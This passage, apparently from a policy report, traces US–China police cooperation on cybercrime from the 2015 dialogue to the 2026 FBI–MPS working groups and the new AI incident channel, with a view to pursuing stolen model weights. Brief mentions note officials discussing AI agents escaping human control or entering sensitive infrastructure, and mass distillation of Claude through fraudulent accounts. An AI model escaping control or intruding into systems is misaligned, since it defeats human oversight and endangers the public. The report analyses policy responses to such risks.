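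The third meeting took place in Washington on December 7, 2016, six weeks before Lynch and Johnson left office. The ministers welcomed the launch of the hotline, which the MPS had described as running in August, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. Officials had also held seminars in China on protecting networks and on terrorist use of technology. The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) refers to a "Status Report on U.S./China Cybercrime Cases", which the two sides planned to keep using to evaluate their casework. They also agreed to choose priority cases, mainly in hacking and online fraud.

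Some of the earlier plans had made little progress. In December the two sides were still proposing to exchange malware samples and malicious internet addresses regularly, which suggests that the regular exchange promised in June had not begun. The joint summary contains nothing about the second tabletop exercise. Intellectual-property theft was no longer on the list of crimes for joint casework, although both governments repeated their pledge not to commit it. Hackers' theft of model weights would still have been covered as hacking. The ministers also recommended meeting once a year instead of twice.

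The dialogue was therefore better at producing procedures than results that outsiders could check. None of the three summaries gives the number of requests either side sent, how many the other side answered or how long the answers took, although reviewing this was the dialogue's main task. They don't name a solved case either. There also appears to be no public account of officials using the hotline in a real investigation.

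### The arrests of 2015

China's most striking response to an American request came before the dialogue first met. One or two weeks before Xi's visit, Chinese police arrested a handful of hackers from a list that American law enforcement and intelligence agencies had handed over, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China Cuffs Hackers at Request of US Officials*, which relays the Washington Post. The hackers had stolen commercial secrets from American firms to sell or pass on to Chinese state-run companies, according to the journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2015). A case in which hackers stole model weights for a Chinese company would be much like this one, apart from the type of secret.

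The arrests were unusual because the victims were American. In the summer of 2015 the MPS had arrested about 15,000 people in a campaign against online crime, but the victims in those cases were Chinese, as Brookings' *Does America want China arresting hackers?* points out. The commentary also warns that the arrested hackers might be contractors used as scapegoats for a much larger operation. Another concern is reciprocity. China could send the United States its own list of intrusions to investigate, and if American officials refused to investigate one, they might reveal that their own spies were responsible.

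China had detained a hacker at American request at least once before. NASA's inspector general told Congress in 2012 that Chinese authorities had detained a Chinese national in December 2010 for breaking into seven NASA systems, many of which held export-restricted data. They held him under administrative law, which in China normally means days in custody and no criminal conviction. Krebs could not find out whether the man ever stood trial.

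A second set of claims concerned the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees. Hackers had taken data on more than 22 million people, including security clearance applications and 5.6 million fingerprints. Such files are much more useful to a spy agency than to a fraudster. On December 2, 2015, the day after the dialogue's first meeting, China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced that an investigation had found that the OPM breach was a criminal case and not a state-sponsored attack. The Washington Post reported the same day that, shortly before Xi's visit, China had arrested hackers it linked to the breach.

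American officials could not confirm that the arrested people were the culprits. One official told the Post that China had a history of arresting people for things they didn't do (Poplin, 2015, *China Claims OPM Hack was "Criminal"; Arrests Hackers It Says were Responsible*). Xinhua did not say who had investigated or whether the United States agreed with the finding. It is also unclear whether these were the same hackers whose arrest the Post had revealed in October. The October reports concerned attacks on companies and did not link the suspects to OPM, according to Nextgov's *China has arrested alleged OPM hackers* (2015). But a Reuters article in the International Business Times says that Chinese officials had told the Americans by October that one suspect was involved in the OPM breach.

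Outside experts doubted the criminal explanation. John Hultquist, then at the security firm iSight Partners, said the digital evidence and the hackers' other targets, such as the health insurer Anthem, pointed to people working for China's government. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the stolen records had not turned up on black markets, where criminals would be expected to sell them. He called China's account a face-saving way of denying responsibility while promising to jail someone. Some American officials thought MSS contractors might have broken in on their own initiative, knowing the agency would want the data, which would make China's account partly true.

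Beijing can punish someone for a theft without admitting state involvement if it calls the theft criminal. This makes arrests easier to obtain, but in 2015 the Americans apparently received nothing they could use to check them. The suspects' names, the charges and the evidence did not become public, and no public trial seems to have followed. After a weight theft, a lab could not tell from news of unnamed arrests whether police had found the file or how many copies remained. The FBI would do better to ask for details it could check, such as the hash of the seized file and a list of the devices that held it.

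### Whether commercial hacking fell

Chinese hacking of American companies fell, although most of the evidence comes from one security firm. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the firm believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American organisations' networks. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives FireEye's monthly figures as more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that private security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its pledge.

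FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, so it may have missed quieter hackers. But it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese activity. Its executives blamed that decline when the company announced in August 2016 that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016). The heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also reported a decline.

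The hacking continued. FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups broke into four firms in the semiconductor industry, though FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company. FireEye said the software was equally suited to military and commercial use, so it could not tell from the theft alone whether the hackers had broken the pledge. The theft of frontier model weights would raise the same difficulty, because they also have both military and commercial uses.

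It is hard to credit the accord with the whole decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before it was signed. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from Washington. Lewis thought China was keeping the agreement because it wanted to modernise its army and reduce corruption, including military units' private sale of stolen secrets. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, argues that American exposure of the hackers helped Xi discover what his own officials were doing. On this view, that information mattered more than American threats.

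Others give American pressure more credit. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, argued that charges, sanctions and diplomacy had worked together. FireEye's figures fit the charges better than the sanctions, since the decline began soon after the United States charged the five officers in May 2014. MIT Technology Review reported that intrusions were down to about ten a month at the start of September 2015, only days after newspapers reported in late August that Washington was preparing sanctions. Most of the fall from July's 40 therefore probably came before those reports. FireEye thought it possible that China had arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity before Xi's visit. China may also have moved its hackers to other targets. Segal cites the security firm Kaspersky's finding that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly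 tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. Bloomberg reported his view that hacking and attempted theft had resurged in the previous year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers the possibility that Beijing never meant to give up commercial espionage and only wanted to stop getting caught. Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may have counted the theft of technology with military uses as national-security spying, which the accord allowed. He adds that the Trump administration made that argument easier by treating economic security as part of national security.

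None of this is good evidence about police cooperation. The decline shows that Chinese hackers who worked for the state, or sold to it, held back for a time. But the decline began before the dialogue existed, and it does not show whether the MPS answered the FBI's requests about ordinary criminals.

### The 2017 successor and the lapse

Trump and Xi agreed on four new dialogues at their first meeting, at Mar-a-Lago in April 2017. One of them, the Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue, replaced the 2015 dialogue. It met in Washington on October 4, 2017, with Attorney General Jeff Sessions, Acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke and Guo as chairs. USITO's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue Held* describes it as continuing and expanding the earlier one.

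Cybercrime was now one of four topics, alongside deportations, drugs and fugitives. According to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017), the two sides agreed to issue travel documents for deportations within 30 days of confirming a person's identity, and to settle the process within three months. They set no such deadlines for cybercrime, but they reaffirmed the 2015 accord, agreed that the documents from the three earlier meetings "remain valid", kept the hotline and promised timely answers to formal requests for evidence.

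Since June, the United States had also handed two suspects over to China, and China had returned two people whom the United States sought through Interpol, according to Xinhua's *Law enforcement, cybersecurity dialogue strengthens China-U.S. cooperation* (2017). The article does not mention whether any of the four was a hacker. The ministers hoped to meet again in 2018, but no second meeting appears to have taken place, and neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue was over.

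Burke suggests that Xi may have regarded the 2015 understanding as a personal commitment to Obama that expired when Trump took office. The October 2017 meeting counts against this, because Guo reaffirmed the accord more than eight months into Trump's presidency. The change of administration probably mattered instead because the cybercrime talks had become part of a package from a single summit, which made them more vulnerable if relations between the two presidents worsened.

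Relations between the two countries soured in 2018, as the trade war began. That October, China pulled out of the next round of the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, another of the four US–China dialogues, and the economic talks had already ended, according to The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018). The law enforcement dialogue did not meet that year either. The wider dispute is the most likely reason it lapsed, although neither government seems to have confirmed this.

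Renewed hacking is a less convincing main cause. The dialogue existed to handle complaints about hacking, so a rise in complaints was a reason to hold another meeting. But the hacking made the talks look less useful to Washington, which by November 2018 was again bringing charges and considering sanctions. Geller reports that experts believe the hacking resumed as trade tensions rose, so trade tensions may underlie both explanations.

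China had also suspended the earlier working group in 2014 over a dispute about its military officers. Both times, cooperation against ordinary criminals suffered because of a conflict that didn't involve them. A gang that stole a model's weights in 2019 would have benefited from the lapse. The guidelines and the hotline work plan may still have been formally in force, but the ministers who were supposed to make their officials respond had stopped meeting.

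## Whether the police channel is open: suspension in 2022, restoration and the working groups of 2026

The ministers had stopped meeting by 2018, but American and Chinese police still worked together on some individual cases. China formally halted this cooperation on August 5, 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. As of December 2026 the police channel is open again, and the FBI says it is busier than ever. But it covers only a few types of crime, and neither side lists hacking among them.

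### What stopped in 2022

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight measures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). Three ended military talks, and one halted talks on climate change. The other four suspended cooperation on repatriating illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal matters, transnational crime and drugs. An FBI agent investigating a theft of model weights would have lost both of the usual routes to China, police-to-police cooperation and mutual legal assistance.

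Jacob Braun, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security under President Biden, told ProPublica that there was "zero cooperation". He and his colleagues could not get the Chinese on the phone even about child pornography, a crime that both governments want to stop and that is unrelated to Taiwan. Rahul Gupta, who ran drug policy at the White House, said that requests to Beijing about drug smuggling had stalled, according to the South China Morning Post's *White House confirms China has stopped anti-drug cooperation*. "Zero" may be a slight exaggeration, because the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) gave the MPS a tip in 2023 that eventually led to convictions, though the tip may have come after cooperation resumed that November.

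Cooperation had been fading well before the announcement. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies illegal economies, traces the decline to 2020 in *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (Brookings, 2024). China had put all fentanyl-type drugs under control in May 2019 and expected lower tariffs and less rivalry in return. She argues that it got neither and had lost interest in working with American police by the end of 2021. From November 2021 the two governments exchanged lists of demands about fentanyl without reaching agreement, according to Semafor.

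China blamed American sanctions. In May 2020 the Commerce Department put the MPS's Institute of Forensic Science on its Entity List, which restricts access to American goods and technology, because of the institute's part in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. A Chinese official later said that sanctions had "seriously eroded" cooperation on drugs. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, called the Chinese account misleading and said that Beijing had been reducing cooperation since 2019. On either account, Chinese police had become less helpful to American agents at least two years before Beijing announced the suspension.

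### What each side traded to restart it

Biden and Xi agreed to resume cooperation on drugs at their meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The next day the Commerce Department took the forensic institute off the Entity List. *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) gives the American explanation that the listing had been a barrier to cooperation. *Two Chinese institutes removed from US 'Entity List'* (Yang, 2023) reports a statement by China's narcotics commission that the United States had also lifted restrictions on China's National Narcotics Laboratory. Removal requires a unanimous vote of a committee that includes the State and Defense Departments (Federal Register, 2023), so the decision had support across the administration.

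The United States had therefore given up a human rights sanction to get police cooperation back, which may have taught Beijing that it can suspend cooperation and get concessions for restoring it. Felbab-Brown, however, thinks China resumed cooperation mainly to steady its relationship with the United States, and that American pressure also helped. In 2023 the Justice Department charged Chinese chemical sellers, the State Department refused visas to some Chinese officials and executives, and Washington formed a coalition of nearly 100 countries against synthetic drugs, which China declined to join.

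The new counternarcotics group first met in Beijing on January 30, 2024. According to the White House (2024), the two sides discussed coordinating police action, the misuse of chemicals and pill presses, and the traffickers' finances. Senior officials met again in Washington that July and reviewed recent arrests. In November 2024 the MPS told the Justice Department that it had made arrests at Hubei Aoks, a chemical company that American prosecutors had charged, and that the company had been dissolved. Liu (2026) cautions in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* that the case shows Beijing can act against a particular firm when politics allow, but doesn't prove systematic enforcement.

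The DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024 but kept those in Beijing and Hong Kong. It never publicly explained why, though its head reportedly told staff that the closures would save resources. Agents in the two closed offices had struggled to get visas, according to the Associated Press's *DEA closing 2 offices in China*, and an American official told the AP that Chinese cooperation was largely in name only.

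Cooperation in other suspended areas resumed with less publicity. In mid-2024 the Department of Homeland Security flew 116 Chinese migrants home on its first large charter flight to China since 2018. Work on transnational crime resumed one subject at a time. But neither government appears to have announced that legal assistance resumed, and neither mentioned it when they listed the subjects of their cooperation in 2026. Investigators could therefore have a working police channel and still lack a reliable way to get evidence into court.

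In February 2025 President Trump put an extra 10% tariff on Chinese goods, saying that Beijing was failing to stop the sale of fentanyl ingredients, and he doubled it the next month. China replied that the tariffs "dealt a heavy blow" to cooperation on drugs. On October 30, 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and made a deal in which Trump halved the fentanyl tariff to 10% and Xi agreed to control exports of the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug. Trump then sent Kash Patel, the FBI director, to Beijing to make sure the deal was "solidified", according to The Washington Times (2025). Patel arrived on November 7 and stayed for about a day. Neither government announced the trip, the first by an FBI director in more than a decade, as The Star's *US outlines agreement with China to curb fentanyl chemicals as tariffs ease* (2025) noted. Days later, China restricted exports of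 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down this tariff, along with the others Trump had imposed under emergency powers. China still added more chemicals to its export controls around Trump's meetings with Xi in May and September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), so fear of this tariff can't be what keeps China cooperating now. More likely, Beijing wants to protect the wider trade truce and the two presidents' relationship, and the police channel benefits from both.

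### How the FBI–MPS working groups operate

*Under Patel, FBI forges unprecedented law enforcement ties with China, Russia* (Winter, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the present arrangement, based on Reuters interviews with Patel. The FBI and the MPS cooperate in four working groups, on cyber fraud, violent crimes against children, counternarcotics and fugitives. MPS officers visit the United States one month, and FBI agents visit China the next. Patel said the Chinese side is in touch every day between visits, "which has also never happened before". He has also brought MPS officials to several FBI facilities to share intelligence. He described the exchanges as narrow and limited to the four subjects, and said information on these has to flow both ways.

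For a weight theft, it matters whether the first working group covers all cybercrime or only fraud. Il Foglio's *Patel's FBI announces that it has found two new allies* (2026), which draws on the Reuters interviews, calls the group's subject cybercrime. But Reuters wrote "cyber fraud", and the Chinese wording is narrower still. When Patel met Wang Xiaohong, the minister of public security, in Beijing on July 24, 2026, Wang listed drug control, telecom and online fraud, child pornography, money laundering and the pursuit of fugitives, according to Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official meets FBI director* (2026). Both sides agreed to deepen cooperation. Patel's statement on the meeting mentioned scam centres, violent crimes against children, the fugitive task force and fentanyl ingredients. The Straits Times' *China's top police chief and FBI director pledge closer law enforcement cooperation*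 (2026) reported that the two forces had exchanged wanted fugitives in the days before the meeting.

Sources disagree about when the arrangement began. Winter dates it to a visit by Trump to China in May 2025, followed by two trips by Patel. Trump didn't visit China that month; his Beijing summit was in May 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Even with the year corrected, Winter's order of events is wrong, because Patel's first trip, in November 2025, came before the summit. Il Foglio reports that the dialogue began after the Busan meeting, which fits the other evidence much better. Patel flew to Beijing a week after Busan, and The Washington Times reported that month that the two countries were setting up a joint working group on drugs. The groups on fraud, children and fugitives probably followed over the next few months.

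The arrangement is therefore about a year old and has operated only during a trade truce. The DEA has run a drug intelligence group with China since 2002. The group has met less than once every two years on average, and held its eleventh meeting in Colorado Springs in February 2026. The Chinese side included the national prosecution office, the central bank and customs, according to the DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People's Republic of China*, and these don't seem to belong to the FBI's groups. A weight-theft case would need prosecutors early, to settle which offence the Chinese police should open a case under, so the DEA's group may be the better model.

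### The results each side claims

An internal FBI memo seen by Reuters credits cooperation with the MPS for nine arrests, the closure of two chemical plants and three websites, and seizures of fentanyl ingredients in 2026. The memo doesn't give locations. In May, the FBI and the MPS joined Dubai's police in a raid on a scam centre. In June, Chinese police worked with the FBI's office in Omaha, Nebraska, against an international child abuse network, and police arrested 16 suspects.

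China has published more detail about one drug case. In early May 2026 the United States gave the MPS information on two Chinese nationals whom it suspected of selling ingredients for synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that mimic cannabis. Chinese police found that the lead matched a case they were already investigating and merged the two. In mid-August they arrested 21 people in Hebei province and elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the two suspects were among them. American police had already arrested two US citizens who allegedly made the drugs and distributed them in prisons.

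The tip took more than three months to produce arrests, even though Chinese police had a head start. That is reasonable for a drug network, whose members will probably still be trading three months later, but someone who has stolen a weights file could sell it many times in that time. An FBI agent would need to ask the MPS to act quickly on steps such as preserving a server, separately from the investigation. The daily contact that Patel describes should make that easier.

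China doesn't list the chemicals involved as controlled substances, and in 2024 Felbab-Brown reported that Beijing was still insisting it could not prosecute people for selling such chemicals. The August arrests are encouraging because they suggest that Chinese police can find a legal basis when they want one, though the published accounts don't give the charges.

The DEA's 2023 tip led to convictions for selling stimulants that China controls. Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that a Wuhan court sentenced a father and son to six years and five and a half years in prison in August 2026 for "illegal operations", a broad offence of doing business without the necessary permission. The sentences came about three years after the tip.

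The two police forces reported all these results themselves, and outsiders can check few of them. The MPS said in December 2025 that the two countries had jointly investigated several drug cases, but it gave no details, according to the Congressional Research Service. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called cooperation on fentanyl ingredients "a work in progress" in July 2026. Neither side has claimed a joint case against hackers who broke into a company.

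### Is the arrangement worth the risk?

Patel argues that the United States should work with China wherever it can get "wins for America", and that the FBI can manage the danger. He says the arrangement doesn't replace the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Braun's experience in 2022 and 2023 is a good argument for Patel's position, because the FBI needs someone to call when a case leads to China, even if it has little trust in that person.

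Felbab-Brown also supports cooperation but is much less sure what it has achieved. She told Reuters that it was useful and had contributed "to some extent" to the fall in American overdose deaths, but that it was hard to know how much. Other possible causes include the spread of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from a peak of 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,400 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. Liu cites research suggesting that a shock to the fentanyl supply began in mid or late 2023, possibly linked to Chinese controls on ingredients, but warns that this is not settled. The FBI–MPS groups explain little of the decline, since most of it happened before Patel's first trip to Beijing, and their value for cybercrime is even less certain.

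Jeff Crocker, an FBI supervisory agent who retired in 2024, called China and Russia "our enemies, period". He told Reuters that their agents would use any access to American facilities to infiltrate them and that the visits were "great cover". Patel replied that the FBI vets its visitors and takes countermeasures. Three former employees said the countermeasures are usually electronic and physical surveillance.

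The FBI may not have enough people for surveillance. NPR's *As Trump focuses the FBI on immigration, counterintelligence is falling behind* (2026) cites five anonymous sources who said that counterintelligence squads in many field offices have only 50% to 60% of their positions filled, and that the bureau had moved agents to violent crime and immigration. An FBI spokesperson called this false and said that the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people, including staff from other agencies. Both accounts could be true, because task forces can grow while the specialist squads shrink. If the squads are as understaffed as NPR's sources say, each monthly visit takes agents away from watching other suspected spies.

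Crocker's objection is strongest against the visits, which a weight-theft case hardly depends on. An FBI agent can ask the MPS to preserve a server by telephone or email, without letting anyone into an FBI building. The FBI could cut back the visits and keep most of what it would need for such a case.

### Where weight theft would fit

The cyber fraud group is the natural place to raise a weight theft, but only some thefts would fit. If a scam gang used stolen weights to write messages to its victims, both police forces could treat the case as online fraud. Selling a fake copy of the weights would also be fraud. But a hacker who steals real weights from a lab and sells them to a willing buyer hasn't defrauded the buyer. American prosecutors might still charge him with wire fraud, but in China "telecom and online fraud" mostly means swindling ordinary people out of their savings.

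The other groups are less useful. The fugitive group could help once the United States has charged a named person who is in China, but the stolen weights will probably have spread by then. The children's group would matter only if criminals used a stolen model to produce child abuse material. Cooperation on money laundering, which is on China's list but has no FBI group of its own, might let Chinese police trace a seller's cryptocurrency.

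The FBI director and the minister of public security could probably add a fifth working group, but they would want their presidents' approval. The existing groups don't appear to rest on a treaty, and Patel has said that he adapts the approach to each country. He also said that he went to Beijing in 2025 at Trump's direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says China agreed to stop production of fentanyl ingredients* (2025), and the ministry presents its cooperation as carrying out what Trump and Xi agreed. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. They had already agreed to improve communication about AI risks, but diplomats handle that, and neither government seems to have proposed a police group on AI theft.

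Beijing would have reasons to hesitate over a group on stolen AI, which would invite American complaints about Chinese companies, including complaints about distillation. China would also expect something in return, such as American help when someone steals from a Chinese lab, and the FBI might not want to give it. The two sides could more easily agree to let the cyber fraud group pass on urgent requests about break-ins at companies. The 2015 dialogue set a precedent by putting hacking and online fraud on the same list of joint casework.

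### The next dispute

Felbab-Brown thinks China is unlikely to stop using police cooperation as a tool of its foreign policy. The United States has long tried to separate the two, without success. If she is right, the channel will stay open as long as Beijing finds the wider relationship worth protecting, and a good record on joint cases won't keep it open after that.

The wider relationship had several weak points in late 2026. Ng reported that new American restrictions on advanced AI chips caused renewed friction before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the trade truce was due to end on January 10, 2027. The relationship also depends heavily on the two leaders. Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..."

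So far, China does not appear to have suspended any cooperation in response to US sanctions and arrests. Since October the United States has sanctioned the firms connected to Linwei Ding and charged a Chinese citizen, Di Jin, with working as an unregistered agent for Chinese intelligence, which she denies. An FBI deputy director told Congress in November that the bureau had made 75 China-related arrests under its current leadership and had Chinese economic espionage cases open in all 55 field offices, according to Outlook India's *US Indicts Chinese Woman Accused Of Gathering Intelligence For Beijing* (2026). Beijing seems willing to tolerate arrests and sanctions while the presidents are still making deals.

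Taiwan would be a harder test for the police channel. Biden had no authority to stop Pelosi from visiting the island in 2022, and Trump would have no more control over a Democratic Speaker after the party's victory in the November midterm elections. An expired truce would probably do less immediate damage, unless new tariffs followed. China complained about the fentanyl tariffs in 2025 but continued talks on drugs.

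A theft of American weights could also cause a dispute that closes the channel. Drug dealers and scammers embarrass Beijing, but AI is an industry in which it competes with the United States. If American politicians blamed China for the theft before investigators knew who had done it, the MPS would have a reason to stop answering the FBI's requests. The FBI would have the best chance of a reply if it sent its first request before the theft became news.

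Beijing might not announce the next suspension, at least at first. Warning signs would include visa delays like those the DEA's agents faced, a cancelled monthly visit, and messages that go unanswered for days. An agent who saw these signs would have to send any outstanding preservation requests at once, even if the case was not ready, because the person receiving them might not be allowed to reply a week later.

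## Raising a theft in the governments' AI talks

The FBI–MPS working groups cover a short list of crimes that doesn't include hacking, but the two governments have also been talking about AI since May 2026. Trump and Xi discussed it at summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The theft of a frontier model's weights seems to fit that channel, but finance officials and diplomats have led the talks, and a message to them might not reach anyone who could seize a server.

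### What the two sides agreed

The talks followed alarm about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. In April 2026 the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that officials worried criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system. During the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would discuss best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. This is the closest any American statement about the talks comes to mentioning weight theft, since stealing the weights is the most complete way to get hold of a closed model.

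China described the outcome more vaguely. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, China announced a dialogue on AI with no time frame, and Washington had issued no similar statement about a week after the summit. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Bessent had also promised a "protocol", but neither government appears to have published one.

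On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Bessent later said that they had discussed AI agents that escape human control and nonstate actors who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they left out chip export controls.

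Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments then announced, in almost identical sentences, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Beijing said it respected the American wording but kept its own. These sentences seem to be all the published text on the channel.

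The two sides still had most of the details to settle. On October 3, a week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Bessent planned to propose a process for the two countries to notify each other when something goes wrong with AI, and that he thought Beijing would agree. In a speech on November 10, he described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (*U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, EconoTimes, 2026).

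The Shenzhen summit on November 19 added little that would help with a theft. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and drug control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that no details had followed. Trump has since said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). As of early December, the two governments do not appear to have held another AI meeting or published another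 AI document since Shenzhen.

### Would a stolen model count as an incident?

The White House fact sheet from September does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Before the Shenzhen summit, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, said the channel's value would depend on whether the text defined the term. His first example of what might count as an incident was "A stolen model?", quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

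The American statements give some support for including theft. Bessent said in May that the aim was to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, which would include a gang that stole weights. His September proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, and the Commerce Department had already restricted exports of Mythos that summer. But Bessent was describing what he wanted, and China has not publicly accepted any of his descriptions as a definition.

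The channel also seems to be designed for a different problem. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The country whose agents did it would need to assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. After a weight theft, the United States would instead be calling as the victim, and it would want China to act.

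The September sentences do not oblige China to do anything. In the 2015 accord, the two governments promised timely answers to requests to investigate cybercrime and collect electronic evidence. The 2026 text has no such promise, so a Chinese official could acknowledge an American warning, do nothing more, and still meet every published commitment.

Experts disagree about whether the talks should cover theft. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks they could produce a "crisis management mechanism" in which the governments define red lines on several dangers, including model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for now. They want technical experts to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining, and to build trust before anyone proposes red lines. They would let the two sides contact each other between meetings about urgent matters.

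Triolo's proposal would be more useful to police, but MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about how far the governments will go soon. Even the modest exchange they describe would be awkward if it covered weight theft. The two governments can compare ways of testing a model for dangerous knowledge without much risk, but American officials would be far less willing to tell a government they accuse of stealing technology how laboratories protect their weights.

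Washington could still report a theft through the channel. Because "incident" is undefined, it could call almost anything an incident, and China would find it hard to object to receiving a warning. The channel's vagueness would matter more if Washington asked for help.

### Who would receive the message

Neither government appears to have announced who staffs the channel. Bessent has led for the United States, and his counterpart in the New York talks, He, also handles trade. China's foreign ministry announced the September agreement. Before the first meeting, Beijing was rumoured to be considering Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, as head of its delegation. No police official has a publicly announced role.

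When the two governments met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Triolo warns that a senior Chinese figure would help only if both sides also brought people who understood cyber operations, AI and intelligence. To deal with a weight theft, they would also need someone who could order a search.

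The FBI would have to brief the Treasury before the Treasury could raise a theft with He's office. Someone there would then have to pass it to the MPS, which would have to find the right local police. These steps could easily take longer than a thief needs to copy the file to another server, so the FBI should send its preservation request straight to its contacts at the MPS without waiting for the diplomats.

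The AI channel could then support that request. An MPS officer who works on fraud may not dare to help with a politically sensitive hacking case without approval from above, which a vice premier could help obtain. A short message could state that the FBI has asked for a particular server's data, that it believes private criminals are responsible, and that the matter is urgent.

Such a message would spread news of the theft beyond the police, possibly to intelligence officials who would want the weights themselves. If investigators had not yet identified the thief, the sender should say so, because the evidence might later implicate the MSS.

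Both governments mentioned recent fentanyl arrests in their September statements, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government appears to have used its statement to connect the AI channel to the police.

### The quarrel over distillation

American laboratories and officials accused Chinese companies of taking their technology during much of 2026. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. By May three major American developers had reported distillation attacks, according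 to CSIS. American law enforcement and intelligence officials made similar accusations in September, the month of Xi's visit.

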